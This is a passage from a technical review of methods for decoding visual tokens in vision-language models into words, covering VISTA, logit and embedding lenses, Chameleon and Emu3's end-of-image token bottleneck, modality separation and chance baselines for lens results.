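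A second check would be to fit the translator on images paired with other images' targets. A tuned lens fitted this way can still learn which words are common but not what the patches show. Any remaining success comes from word frequencies or lenient judging.

### Training the projector with a text autoencoder

Instead of translating visual tokens after training, Kravets and colleagues train the projector to produce tokens that a text autoencoder can already describe. Their method, VISTA, keeps the image encoder and the language model frozen and adds the autoencoder's reconstruction error to the usual loss:

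$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell \in M} \big\| \text{SAE}_\ell(h_\ell) - h_\ell \big\|_2^2$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the loss on the answer's words, $h_\ell$ is a visual token's vector at layer $\ell$, and $\text{SAE}_\ell(h_\ell)$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of that vector. $M$ contains the first five layers. The autoencoders were trained only on text and stay frozen here. To lower the second term, the projector has to output tokens that the autoencoders can reconstruct from text features.

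Kravets and colleagues measured the effect with the same description test as Venhoff and colleagues, in which an image passes if at least one of its three strongest features has a fitting description. On average, the share of images that passed about tripled. Llama 3.1, whose visual tokens never came to resemble text features without the extra loss, reached rates similar to Gemma's with it. The rate also held up on 500 images in styles that differ from the training photographs.

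#### Where the matches are

The matching rate describes whole images, so it doesn't show that each patch has a fitting description. To test this, Kravets and colleagues checked, for each feature that matched an object in the picture, whether the token that activated it most strongly lay inside the object's bounding box. In Gemma-2-2B, the token was inside the box 92.7% of the time with DINOv2, 70.2% with I-JEPA and 20.1% with CLIP.

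With CLIP, a feature for "cat" therefore usually came from a token elsewhere in the image. Kravets and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's training, which rewards a good summary of the whole image but does little to keep information in its original place. Sink tokens may also contribute, because of their length. So the word read from a token may describe something in the image that is not in that token's patch.

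#### The effect on performance

The effect of the autoencoder loss on benchmark scores depended on the language model. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the score first without the loss and then with it. Besides MME and GQA, the table includes POPE, a set of questions about whether particular objects are in the picture.

| Language model | Image encoder | MME perception | GQA | POPE (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
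| Gemma-2-2B | CLIP | 994 → 943 | 43.0 → 41.0 | 80.2 → 75.1 |
| | DINOv2 | 942 → 881 | 43.5 → 42.1 | 72.5 → 74.9 |
| | I-JEPA | 907 → 719 | 40.5 → 39.2 | 76.4 → 69.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | CLIP | 1198 → 1042 | 49.6 → 44.2 | 82.5 → 77.0 |
| | DINOv2 | 1171 → 1086 | 47.4 → 47.3 | 83.0 → 82.0 |
| | I-JEPA | 1064 → 1032 | 44.9 → 42.4 | 78.5 → 79.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CLIP | 996 → 1062 | 41.3 → 44.5 | 76.5 → 79.6 |
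| | DINOv2 | 1015 → 1175 | 41.0 → 51.6 | 78.5 → 83.3 |
| | I-JEPA | 884 → 972 | 39.6 → 44.5 | 77.6 → 78.0 |

All three of Llama's scores rose with every encoder. The Gemma models' MME and GQA scores fell with every encoder, though some GQA losses were very small. Kravets and colleagues suggest that the constraint uses up some of a small model's limited capacity. This doesn't explain why Gemma-2-9B lost more than Gemma-2-2B with CLIP, or why Llama gained although it is slightly smaller than Gemma-2-9B.

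Vector length may be a better explanation. The autoencoder's error grows with a token's length, so the projector can lower the loss just by making visual tokens shorter. In the retraining experiment by Li and colleagues, shorter tokens also helped a Llama model more than a Qwen model. Shorter tokens might therefore account for part of VISTA's gains in Llama and some of the improvement in matching. Training another projector with a length penalty instead of the autoencoder would test this.

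In tests on Gemma-2-2B with DINOv2, constraining more layers improved the matching rate up to a point, but constraining all of them lowered it again in the last layers. Kravets and colleagues chose to constrain five layers because that version's benchmark scores stayed closest to those of the unconstrained model.

The low scores of the unconstrained models suggest that ordinary training does not naturally produce visual tokens made of text features. If it did, VISTA's extra loss would have had little to change. VISTA shows that a linear projector can satisfy both losses fairly well, and the fall in Gemma's benchmark scores gives a rough idea of how much the extra loss hurts performance. VISTA also gives researchers features that already have descriptions, which Kravets and colleagues used to edit what the model reports seeing.

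### Training patches to predict words

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki train visual tokens on the logit lens reading itself. Their loss needs a target word $v$, such as "cat", and a bounding box that shows which patches contain the object. If $P$ is the set of all patches and $P'$ the set inside the box, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lens}} = \frac{1}{|P'|}\sum_{s \in P'} -\log p(v \mid h_s) \;+\; \frac{1}{|P \setminus P'|}\sum_{s \in P \setminus P'} -\log\big(1 - p(v \mid h_s)\big)$$

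where $p(v \mid h_s)$ is the probability that the logit lens gives the word at patch $s$. A patch inside the box with a probability of 0.1 for "cat" adds 2.30 to the first sum, and one with a probability of 0.5 adds only 0.69. Outside the box, the penalty grows with the probability. For a phrase such as "a woman in a blue shirt", the researchers apply the loss to "woman", "blue" and "shirt" separately and average the results.

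They add this loss to the usual one with a weight of 0.5 and apply it only at the last layer. They then fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B with and without it:

| Test | LLaVA original | LLaVA usual loss | LLaVA both losses | Qwen original | Qwen usual loss | Qwen both losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining a described object from lens scores (overlap, %) | 59.4 | 61.2 | 67.8 | 63.2 | 65.1 | 71.2 |
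| Naming objects present or absent (POPE accuracy, %) | 86.2 | 90.0 | 92.4 | 86.8 | 90.5 | 93.9 |
| Pointing to an object's centre (median error, pixels) | 13.60 | 12.95 | 9.21 | 7.07 | 6.95 | 6.30 |
| General questions (VQAv2, %) | 78.8 | 78.9 | 79.0 | 80.5 | 80.6 | 80.9 |
| General questions (GQA, %) | 62.0 | 61.9 | 62.1 | 60.4 | 60.5 | 60.7 |

The lens scores also became more concentrated on the right object. The ratio of the average score inside the object's box to the average over the whole image was about three times as high as with the usual loss.

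The lens scores were expected to improve because the loss trains them directly. The POPE and pointing results are more interesting because the model has to answer in text. The pointing test also used object categories that were new to the fine-tuned models. To test transfer further, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki fine-tuned Qwen only on descriptions of objects and then ran POPE. Accuracy rose from 86.8% to 87.9% with both losses and fell to 86.3% with the usual loss alone.

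These gains don't show that the model answers by reading the word "cat" from the patch. No text position can attend to a visual token's final vector, so the word that the loss trains into that vector plays no direct part in the answer. The benefit must come from changes to the weights and to the vectors in earlier layers. The loss also uses labels for which patches contain the object, and the comparison model trains without them. Some of the gain may come from this extra information, which might also have helped in another form.

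The loss also has a problem when a picture contains two objects of the same kind. Suppose a picture shows two women and the description refers to the one in blue. The other woman's patches are outside the box, so the second term lowers their probability of "woman". When the image comes before the text, her visual tokens can't depend on which woman the description will mention. If another training example describes her, the loss raises the probability it lowered before. Treating every labelled woman's patches as positive would avoid this for the word "woman", but the loss would then no longer single out the person described.

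### Building visual tokens from word embeddings

A projector can also make every visual token a mixture of words by design. Krojer and colleagues cite AlignVLM, which Masry and colleagues presented in 2025, as an example of a model whose visual tokens are explicit weighted sums over the language model's vocabulary. If the projector gives each vocabulary item $i$ a weight $w_i$, and $E_i$ is the item's input embedding, the visual token is

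$$p = \sum_i w_i E_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

when the sum is a weighted average. Such a token can't be longer than the longest word embedding it draws on, so this design also prevents the large differences in length found in LLaVA-1.5.

A visual token can be read at the input without a lens, because its weights already form a list of words. For example, if "cat" has the embedding $(1, 0)$ and "car" has $(0, 1)$, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give the token $(0.7,\ 0.3)$, which is closer to "cat".

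But the weights can be misleading, because the language model receives only the finished vector, and different mixtures can produce the same one. Suppose a third word, "van", has the embedding $(0.5,\ 0.5)$. The token $(0.5,\ 0.5)$ could then be pure "van" or equal parts "cat" and "car", and the language model would receive the same input either way. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of items in a space of a few thousand dimensions, so many vectors can be produced by more than one mixture. A projector could also spread its weight over thousands of unrelated words to reach a useful point between them.

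An embedding lens would probably give high scores to a model of this kind, but the design guarantees much of that result. The scores wouldn't show whether an ordinary projector, which can place visual tokens anywhere, would place them near words. The Mid-Layer Leap suggests that many ordinary projectors place them closer to text representations from deeper layers. It would be more informative to train both kinds of projector with the same data and language model. If restricting tokens to mixtures of words lowers accuracy only slightly, the tasks tested don't require visual tokens outside that region.

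## Decoding models trained on images from the start

Chameleon, from Meta, and Emu3, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, represent pieces of an image as codes in the same vocabulary as words, and learn to predict both. To read a visual token as a word, we have to exclude the image codes, which the model is trained to predict at that position. In these models, information about an image also tends to collect at the marker just after it, so that marker is the best place to start.

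### Images as vocabulary items

An image tokenizer is a separate network that turns a picture into a grid of codes. In the usual design, its encoder computes a vector $z$ for each cell of the grid and finds the nearest entry $c_j$ in a fixed codebook:

$$k = \arg\min_j \|z - c_j\|$$

The language model receives only the number $k$. A decoder can turn the grid of numbers back into a picture, and the tokenizer is trained to make that picture resemble the original. *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models* (2025) describes encoders of this kind as supervised purely by image reconstruction. A code therefore mostly records properties such as colour and texture, and the same code could represent part of a cat or part of a carpet.

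Chameleon's tokenizer turns a 512-by-512-pixel image into 1,024 codes from a codebook of 8,192, as Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) explain in *MoMa*. All 8,192 codes are in the model's vocabulary of 65,536 items, and the other 57,344 items are for text and special markers. During training, the model predicts the next item at every position, whether it is a word piece or an image code.

Each visual token therefore starts as an exact row of the embedding matrix. If we apply the embedding lens at the input, the nearest row is the token's own code, with a cosine similarity of 1. This match is uninformative, so only the text rows can give a useful reading.

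Two patches with the same code also start with identical vectors, even if one shows a cat and the other a carpet. Chameleon has no encoder like CLIP, so its language model has to combine most of the information from across the picture itself. We should therefore expect its early layers to contain little that could be read as the name of an object. The Mid-Layer Leap may be missing too, since Krojer and colleagues attribute it to the deep image encoder. Applying LatentLens to Chameleon's input tokens would be a good test of their explanation.

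The order of the codes also matters, because most models of this kind apply a causal mask to images as well as text. If a cat is in the lower half of a picture, the visual tokens for the sky above it can't reflect the cat, except through any information about it that the tokenizer put into their codes.

### What the logit lens returns at an image position

At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own prediction for the next item. Inside an image, that is the code of the next patch. Suppose the vocabulary has two image codes and three words, and an image position gives these scores:

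| Item | Score | Probability, all items | Probability, words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code 17 | 9 | 72.9% | |
| Code 402 | 8 | 26.8% | |
| cat | 3 | 0.18% | 66.5% |
| the | 2 | 0.07% | 24.5% |
| car | 1 | 0.02% | 9.0% |

The two columns of probabilities are related by

$$p_{\text{all}}(w) = P(\text{text})\; p_{\text{text}}(w)$$

where $P(\text{text})$ is the total probability of all the words, here 0.27%. Leaving out the image codes doesn't change the order of the words.

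The reading over all items shows what the model predicts next. Code numbers mean nothing to a person, but the tokenizer's decoder can turn the top codes from a layer into a picture, in which each prediction belongs to the following patch. The reading over words shows which word the vector points toward most when image codes are excluded. This is the reading to use for finding "cat" in a patch, but it should be reported with the value of $P(\text{text})$. Otherwise, a reader might take 66.5% to mean that the model was about to output "cat".

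The gradient has the same form as that of the patch loss described earlier, but its target is the correct code. It moves the vector away from every other item in proportion to that item's probability, so once training has made all words improbable at image positions, the gradient has almost no effect on which word ranks first. Chameleon's visual positions therefore give no more reason to expect a fitting word than LLaVA's do, even though only Chameleon's have a loss.

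### Words at Chameleon's image positions

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue that language models represent different kinds of data in a shared space. They applied the logit lens to LLaVA and Chameleon-7B, using 1,000 COCO images with captions. At each patch, they added up the lens probabilities of the nouns in the caption, then averaged the sums over patches. They did the same for an unrelated caption. The matching caption scored higher in both models.

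A second test checked whether the words appeared in the right places. It compared the probability of a patch's own label, such as "dog", with that of a randomly chosen category. The correct labels scored much higher in LLaVA, but in Chameleon they did so at only one middle layer, where the difference was not statistically significant.

Chameleon's image positions therefore seem to contain some readable information about the picture as a whole, but there is little evidence that a patch decodes to its own content. The second test may have been too insensitive, because Wu and colleagues' formula computes probabilities over the whole vocabulary. If image codes take up almost all the probability, a few patches with an unusually high $P(\text{text})$ can dominate the average. Repeating the test with probabilities over words only, or with ranks, would avoid this problem.

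The prompts may also have affected the readings. For Chameleon, the question "What is in the image?" came before the image, so the visual tokens could attend to it. The lens might find fewer nouns if the image came first.

Chameleon can use word vectors at image positions even if its own vectors there don't decode well. Wu and colleagues gave it images containing two colours and chose the patches of one of them. From a given layer onward, they replaced the vectors of those patches with the unembedding vector of a third colour's name minus that of the original colour's name. When they then asked which two colours were in the image, the model's answer contained the new colour and the untouched one more than 80% of the time at the best layers. This suggests that the inserted vector didn't simply make the new colour's name more likely everywhere, since that might have replaced both colours in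 the answer.

The test covered only red, green, blue and black because Chameleon didn't reliably recognize other colors. The result is similar to one from Kachko and colleagues, in which LLaVA responded to text-like vectors at image positions. In both cases, the model can interpret a vector that it may rarely produce at that position itself.

### Images and text in separate regions

*The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, first posted in December 2024 and revised since) gives the most detailed comparison between these models and adapter-based ones. It defines a native model as one that is trained from scratch on images and text, can generate both, and uses neither a pretrained language model nor a text-aligned image encoder such as CLIP. Chameleon and Emu3 meet this definition. The other four models start from a pretrained language model. Of these, LLaVA-OneVision and Pixtral output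 only text, while Janus and VILA-U can also generate images.

Serra and colleagues used 10,000 image-caption pairs to measure the median cosine similarity between image and text vectors at each layer. They also clustered the vectors and checked whether each cluster contained one modality or both.

| Model | Median cosine similarity, early to late layers | Cluster homogeneity, early to late layers |
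|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B and 34B | Below 0.10 throughout | 1 throughout |
| Emu3 | 0.2 to 0 | 1 throughout |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.2 to 0.5 | Almost 1 to about 0.6 |
| Janus, Pixtral and VILA-U | Rises with depth | Falls below 1 in late layers |

Homogeneity measures how much knowing a vector's cluster tells us about its modality:

$$1 - \frac{H(\text{modality} \mid \text{cluster})}{H(\text{modality})}$$

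Here $H$ is entropy, or uncertainty in bits. A score of 1 means that no cluster mixes images and text. LLaVA-OneVision's score of 0.6 could still reflect limited mixing. With equal numbers of image and text vectors, the score would be 0.6 if every cluster were 92% one modality, or if 60% of the vectors were in pure clusters and the rest were in evenly mixed ones.

Chameleon and Emu3 received a perfect score, but Serra and colleagues discarded clusters with fewer than 50 members, so their method could miss small mixed regions like those Kachko and colleagues found in other models.

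Like the modality gap in general, this separation doesn't show whether visual tokens are readable. Wu and colleagues found that Chameleon's vectors for an image were closer to that image's caption than to other captions, despite low similarity overall. But the separation raises the question of how Chameleon gets information from the image to the text.

### The end-of-image token

Chameleon and Emu3 place an end-of-image token between an image and the text that follows. Serra and colleagues found that this one position carries much of the information that text needs from the image.

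They first measured attention, using 10,000 animal photographs, each followed by the text "This animal is a". In Chameleon-7B, the end-of-image token received 40% to 50% of the text's attention to the image between layers 2 and 6. In Emu3, it received more than 30% after layer 10. In LLaVA-OneVision, it received between 10% and 20% in the first half of the model and less after that.

Attention alone can be misleading, because the last image code in Chameleon received 66% to 86% of the text's attention in the middle and late layers but contained almost no information about the animal in the photograph. To measure this information, the researchers found the 30 nearest neighbours of each position's vector among the vectors from other photographs, and counted how many came from photographs of the same kind of animal. With 100 kinds, chance is about 1%. Chameleon's end-of-image token scored above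 40% and Emu3's above 25%, while the last image code scored close to zero.

The likely reason is that the model has to predict different things at the two positions. The end-of-image token always follows an image's last code, so the model can predict it without knowing what the picture shows. The end-of-image token is the first position where the next item can be a word, and a caption's first words depend on the image's content.

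The ordinary image codes in Chameleon and Emu3 had some information about the animal in early layers but gradually lost it after layer 10. In LLaVA-OneVision, the image positions kept it throughout, with scores above 40%. The loss in Chameleon and Emu3 is a problem for the logit lens, which usually works best in late layers. In Chameleon, the image positions seem to contain the least readable information in those layers, perhaps because the model is using them to predict the next code.

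#### Blocking the token

To test whether the models use this information, Serra and colleagues stopped text positions from attending to either the end-of-image token or all the other image positions. The table shows accuracy on VQAv2 (a set of questions about photographs) and caption quality on COCO.

| Model | VQAv2: normal | End-of-image token blocked | Other image positions blocked | COCO: normal | End-of-image token blocked | Other image positions blocked |
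|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Chameleon-34B | 0.59 | 0.39 | – | 0.47 | 0.01 | – |
| Emu3 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Pixtral | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Janus | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| VILA-U | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.02 |

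In Chameleon-7B, blocking the single end-of-image token did more damage than blocking all 1,024 image codes. Results were mixed for Emu3, which also lacks a pretrained text-aligned start. Blocking the end-of-image token halved Emu3's caption score, but on VQAv2 it did less damage than blocking the image codes. The paper states that the single token mattered more in both native models, but its VQAv2 figures for Emu3 contradict this. The researchers tested a version of Emu3 that they had fine-tuned themselves, because the released versions specialize in either generating or understanding images.

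In the four models built on pretrained language models, blocking the end-of-image token made almost no difference. Blocking the other image positions reduced caption scores to nearly zero. But the VQAv2 scores of 0.00 for LLaVA-OneVision and Janus are suspiciously low. Many VQAv2 questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that had lost only the image should still get some right, as Pixtral and VILA-U did. The intervention may have disrupted the ability of LLaVA-OneVision and Janus to answer at all.

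#### Replacing the token

Serra and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, in which they changed what the model reported seeing. They took the end-of-image vector from a photograph of one animal and inserted it at the same layer while the model processed a photograph of another. They measured how similar the new word probabilities $q$ were to those for the first photograph, $p$:

$$\text{similarity} = \sum_i \min(q_i, p_i)$$

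The score is 1 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. It rose sharply about 30% of the way through the network and peaked at 0.86 in the Chameleon models and 0.70 in Emu3. The inserted animal became more probable than the original in about 90% of cases for Chameleon and 75% for Emu3. The replacement had no measurable effect in LLaVA-OneVision.

A short round of fine-tuning can remove this dependence. After Chameleon-7B and Emu3 were trained on 15,000 examples with the end-of-image token hidden from the text, their performance with the token blocked was close to normal. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples did not achieve this. So the architecture doesn't make the bottleneck unavoidable, and a fine-tuned version of Chameleon may not have it.

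#### What to decode first

For a model like Chameleon, it makes sense to apply the lens to the end-of-image token before trying individual patches. The most promising layers start about a third of the way through the model, where replacing the token's vector begins to change the answer. The last few layers may be less useful because they predict the first word after the image, so they could decode to "A" or "The" for every picture. Subtracting the average end-of-image vector over many images would help remove these common words.

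A reading from this token describes the whole image and can't show where an object is. It is still unclear how well the token decodes to words, because Serra and colleagues compared and replaced its vectors but didn't apply a lens to them.

### Why the two modalities stay apart

Serra and colleagues propose three causes for the separation and the bottleneck: training from scratch on both modalities, learning to generate images, and using low-level image codes. Their six models vary on all three:

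| Model | Trained from scratch on both | Generates images | Image input | Modalities mix in late layers | Relies on end-of-image token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | Yes | Yes | Low-level codes | No | Yes |
| Emu3 | Yes | Yes | Low-level codes | No | Partly |
| Janus | No | Yes | Text-aligned encoder | Yes | No |
| VILA-U | No | Yes | Codes from text-aligned features | Yes | No |
| LLaVA-OneVision | No | No | Text-aligned encoder | Yes | No |
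| Pixtral | No | No | Image encoder | Yes | No |

Janus and VILA-U are partial controls for the effect of image generation. Both learn to predict image codes, but their image and text representations still mix, and blocking the end-of-image token has no effect. Learning to generate images is therefore not enough to keep the two kinds of representation separate.

Janus is the weaker of the two controls. It has separate pathways for understanding and generating images, and when it answers a question about a photograph, the input comes from the SigLIP encoder. The visual tokens in these experiments were therefore not the codes that Janus learns to predict. VILA-U is more informative because it converts its visual features into discrete codes. Its results also show that discrete codes alone don't prevent mixing, at least when they carry meaning related to text.

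The comparison can't separate the other two causes, training from scratch and using low-level codes, because Chameleon and Emu3 were both trained from scratch with low-level codes, and the other models have neither feature. Separating them would require a model that adds low-level codes to a pretrained language model, or one trained from scratch with a text-aligned encoder.

### Newer models fill some of the gaps

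Apertus 1.5, an open model from Swiss universities, now provides one of the missing combinations by adding low-level image codes to a pretrained text model. It uses the tokenizer from Emu3.5, the successor to Emu3 (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus 1.5*). The tokenizer assigns one of 131,072 codes to each block of 16 by 16 pixels. The text vocabulary is the same size.

Apertus predicts image codes only in the first stage of its additional training. In later stages it still receives them as input, but the loss covers only text. The developers then removed the output rows for images and audio from the released models, so the logit lens can return only text, and $P(\text{text})$ is 1 at every position. The output therefore looks like LLaVA's, even though the same positions were trained for a time to predict image codes. If the image and text vectors in Apertus mix in late layers, low-level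 codes alone don't cause the separation, although the later stages might have undone a separation that the first stage produced. If the vectors stay apart, the separation doesn't require training from scratch.

Xu and colleagues also summarize an experiment by Kreft that bears on image generation. Kreft added the same codes to Llama 3.2 3B and varied the weight of image codes in the loss while training the model on captioned images. Weighting image codes and text equally led to far worse image understanding than any other setting, and giving image codes no weight was the best single setting. But first training the model to predict codes from images without captions helped, raising accuracy on GQA from 0.50 to 0.54. These results suggest that predicting codes and connecting images to words compete when a model learns both at once. The experiment measured benchmark scores, not the positions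 of vectors, so it is only indirect evidence about the separation.

In Apertus, the embedding rows for new image codes start at about a tenth of the length of the text rows, whereas LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens are much longer than its word embeddings. If the image rows stay short, early layers should be able to change their direction quickly.

The results for Emu3 may not carry over to Emu3.5. Each Emu3.5 code covers four times the area of an Emu3 code, so an image needs about a quarter as many tokens, but fine details suffer. Xu and colleagues found that text was a particular weakness when they reconstructed images from the codes, and a lens can't recover a written word that the codes no longer contain. *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models* reports that Emu3.5 can also predict image codes in parallel, using information from both directions. In that mode, a visual token may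 reflect patches that come after it.

#### Models without image codes

Other recent models drop both the separate image encoder and the codes. According to Xu and colleagues, SenseNova-U1 works directly on pixels, and the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 projects raw image patches into the language model's embedding space. Because the vocabulary contains no image codes, the logit lens returns only words at image positions.

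These visual tokens also reach the language model without the deep processing that CLIP provides. The language model has to identify what they show, as in Chameleon, but the tokens can lie anywhere in the space, as in LLaVA. Such models could help determine whether low-level input is enough to produce a bottleneck. Serra and colleagues say they did not study native models with continuous image input.

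Labels for these models are also unreliable. An and colleagues mark SenseNova-U1 as using discrete codes, while Xu and colleagues describe its input as continuous. It is best to check the released model's input and output matrices for image rows before choosing a lens.

### Measuring the direction between images and text

If a large offset separates images from text, one might want to remove it before decoding. A November 2026 study by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, shows how easily one can estimate that offset badly. The researchers defined a direction between the average text vector and the average visual vector:

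$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{text}} - \mu_{\text{visual}}}{\|\mu_{\text{text}} - \mu_{\text{visual}}\|}$$

They then removed this direction from the model's vectors while it solved problems that contained only text:

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\,(h \cdot v)\,v$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the entire component along $v$. For Chameleon-7B, $v$ was calculated from the rows of the embedding matrix. Removing it at layer 5 lowered accuracy on navigation puzzles by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on logical expressions by 5.6 points. The direction that separates the modalities is therefore also involved in some kinds of reasoning about text.

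The same method failed on the larger Chameleon model. Directions from the embedding matrix or from made-up sequences of codes had no selective effect in any of 19 combinations of layers and strengths. When Zhang and colleagues passed real images through Chameleon's tokenizer and averaged the resulting vectors inside the model, they got a different direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.4 to 0.6 to the earlier one. Removing it in the middle layers hurt navigation by 33.2 points more than it hurt logic. A direction from the embedding matrix had also been ineffective in pilot tests on Emu3.

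This suggests estimating the offset from real images at the layer being decoded. Models such as Janus-Pro (a later version of Janus) and BAGEL need two estimates because they use one kind of visual token for understanding images and another for generating them. In Janus-Pro's understanding pathway, text and visual vectors differ in length by a factor of ten, and this difference dominates the estimated direction. Scaling all vectors to the same length before averaging should reduce this effect.

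Subtracting the average visual vector is also safer than removing everything along $v$. Suppose two patches have values of 10 and 12 along that direction. Subtracting their average leaves −1 and 1, so we can still tell the patches apart, while removing the direction leaves 0 for both. In BAGEL's understanding pathway, $v$ lies close to the direction in which the differences between images and text vary most, so removing it could discard a lot of useful information.

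All of the test problems in this study were text, so it doesn't show what image positions decode to, with or without the offset.

### Lenses still to try

Researchers have tested most lenses for visual tokens on models with an image encoder. Using them on models with image codes requires some changes:

| Lens | What changes with image codes | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Choose between all items and words only | Chameleon, and many with an image encoder |
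| Embedding lens | Leave out image rows, or the input returns its own code | Models with an image encoder |
| LatentLens | The stored text vectors must come from the same model | Models with an image encoder, and a variant on speech codes |
| Tuned lens | Its usual target at an image position is now the next code | Models with an image encoder |
| Jacobian lens | Count effects on text positions only | Models with an image encoder |
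| Text autoencoder | Needs training on the model's own text vectors | Models with an image encoder |

In February 2025, *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* still described the logit lens as a method researchers could potentially use on models that both understand and generate images. The test by Wu and colleagues had already appeared, but it was a small part of a broader paper. Published lens tests on these models still seem to be rare.

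The speech models that Sternberg and colleagues studied are the closest comparison for LatentLens. These models also have discrete codes in their vocabulary, but they started from pretrained language models, and a speech code may be more closely tied to a word than an image code.

The tuned lens is the least promising, because it would learn to predict the next image code more accurately. The Jacobian lens may suit Chameleon better, because it includes any effect a patch has on later text through the end-of-image token. In late layers, once the image information has moved to that token, the measured effect of most patches should be small. Comparing the layer where this effect fades with the layer where replacing the end-of-image token starts to have an effect would show whether the two methods agree on when the information moves.

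## Testing whether a decoded word is present and used

Suppose a lens returns "cat" for a patch of fur. The match may be a coincidence, the word may describe another part of the picture, or the model may never use the information that the word describes. Each possibility needs a separate check, and checking for coincidence takes the least work.

### How often would a word fit by chance?

The simplest baseline scores the same readings against different pictures. With an LLM judge, this means drawing the red box in the same place on another photograph. If, for example, 30% of readings fit their own picture and 25% fit a random one, most of the matches come from common words or a lenient judge.

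Another baseline uses a projector that has barely begun to learn. When Krojer and colleagues applied LatentLens to OLMo with CLIP during training, GPT-5 accepted 11.7% of visual tokens after 100 steps and 71.3% at the end. If the judge accepts every readable token and a share $c$ of the unreadable ones, an observed rate $p$ implies that the share of readable tokens is

$$t = \frac{p - c}{1 - c}$$

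With $p = 0.713$ and $c = 0.117$, this gives 67%. The true chance level could be higher than 11.7%, because a trained projector tends to produce words that suit photographs in general, such as "background". A rough upper limit for $c$ is the 38.1% that GPT-5 accepted after the model learned only to answer "top" or "bottom". Using that limit, with the original model's 72.3% as $p$, lowers the estimate to 55%.

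Some words also score highly on every image. Fan and colleagues found that the sink tokens from LLaVA-1.5's image encoder are nearest to the word piece "igh" whatever the picture shows. A judge will reject "igh", but a common object name is harder to catch. One remedy is to subtract each word's average score over many other images:

$$\tilde{s}_w(h) = s_w(h) - \bar{s}_w$$

Suppose a cat patch gives "dog" a score of 12.5 and "cat" a score of 12.2, while their averages are 12 and 10 (again invented numbers). The lens ranks "dog" first, but subtracting the averages leaves 0.5 for "dog" and 2.2 for "cat", so "cat" now ranks higher.

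Tokens from the same image resemble each other, so 57,600 tokens from 100 images are much weaker evidence than 57,600 independent observations. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole images.

### Does the word appear in the right place?

A decoded word can describe something in the image that isn't in the patch it was decoded from. LatentLens's success rate would be stricter if it counted only words for things visible in the marked region.

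Kravets and colleagues measured location directly in models trained with VISTA, using 380 COCO images. Their score is the share of matching features whose strongest token lay inside the object's bounding box. The scores for Gemma-2-2B appeared earlier, and the table adds those for the other two language models.

| Image encoder | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 92.7% | 91.8% | 91.3% |
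| I-JEPA | 70.2% | 71.7% | 77.0% |
| CLIP | 20.1% | 64.2% | 26.1% |

These scores also need to be compared with chance. If the boxes cover 20% of the picture on average, a random token will fall inside one about 20% of the time, so CLIP's score with Gemma-2-2B might be no better than chance. Scoring the same tokens against boxes from other images would give a baseline.

The same frozen CLIP encoder reached 64.2% with Gemma-2-9B, so its outputs must contain more information about location than its lowest score indicates. The test also uses only the strongest token for each feature. With CLIP and Gemma-2-2B, the strongest tokens across all layers came from only about five positions per image, compared with about nine for DINOv2. A few dominant tokens, perhaps sinks, could therefore account for many of the misses. Veikherman and colleagues' rank score compares whole regions instead, and it distinguished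 objects from their surroundings well in LLaVA-1.6-7B, which also uses CLIP.

If the word "cat" is decoded at patches showing the curtain behind a cat, someone using the decoded words to locate objects will look for the cat in the wrong place. Someone testing whether the model uses the word may edit the cat's own patches, see no change, and wrongly conclude that the information has no effect. Kravets and colleagues show examples of such failed edits in their CLIP model. Subtracting "cat" from the cat's patches left the description of a cat on a striped curtain unchanged. Editing every patch changed the description to a person in a blue jacket by a fence, neither of which was in the picture.

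### Does changing the tokens change the answer?

#### Removing and replacing objects

For their main intervention, Kravets and colleagues used the directions that the text autoencoder assigns to words. To remove an object, they subtracted its direction from the tokens on that object, and to replace it they added the direction of another:

$$h' = h - \beta\, v_{\text{cat}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad h' = h + \alpha\, v_{\text{dog}}$$

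They set both strengths to 10 and made the edit in the first three layers of the Gemma models and the first two of Llama. The test used 100 COCO images in which the object covered 2% to 30% of the picture. An LLM judge then compared the new description with the original description and the image.

A removal failed if the description still named the object. A replacement failed if the new object was missing or the old one remained. Successful edits scored 2 points, or 1 point if the description also contained invented details. The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B and for two existing methods that edit CLIP's vectors instead of the language model's.

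| Method | Removal: clean | Invented details | Failed | Replacement: clean | Invented details | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA, DINOv2 | 47 | 49 | 4 | 59 | 28 | 13 |
| VISTA, I-JEPA | 8 | 25 | 67 | 17 | 47 | 36 |
| VISTA, CLIP | 18 | 4 | 78 | 7 | 4 | 89 |
| DINOv2 without the autoencoder loss | 10 | 2 | 88 | 3 | 0 | 97 |
| VisionSAE, all patches | 11 | 84 | 5 | 8 | 49 | 43 |
| PatchSAE, object's patches | 5 | 55 | 40 | 34 | 31 | 35 |

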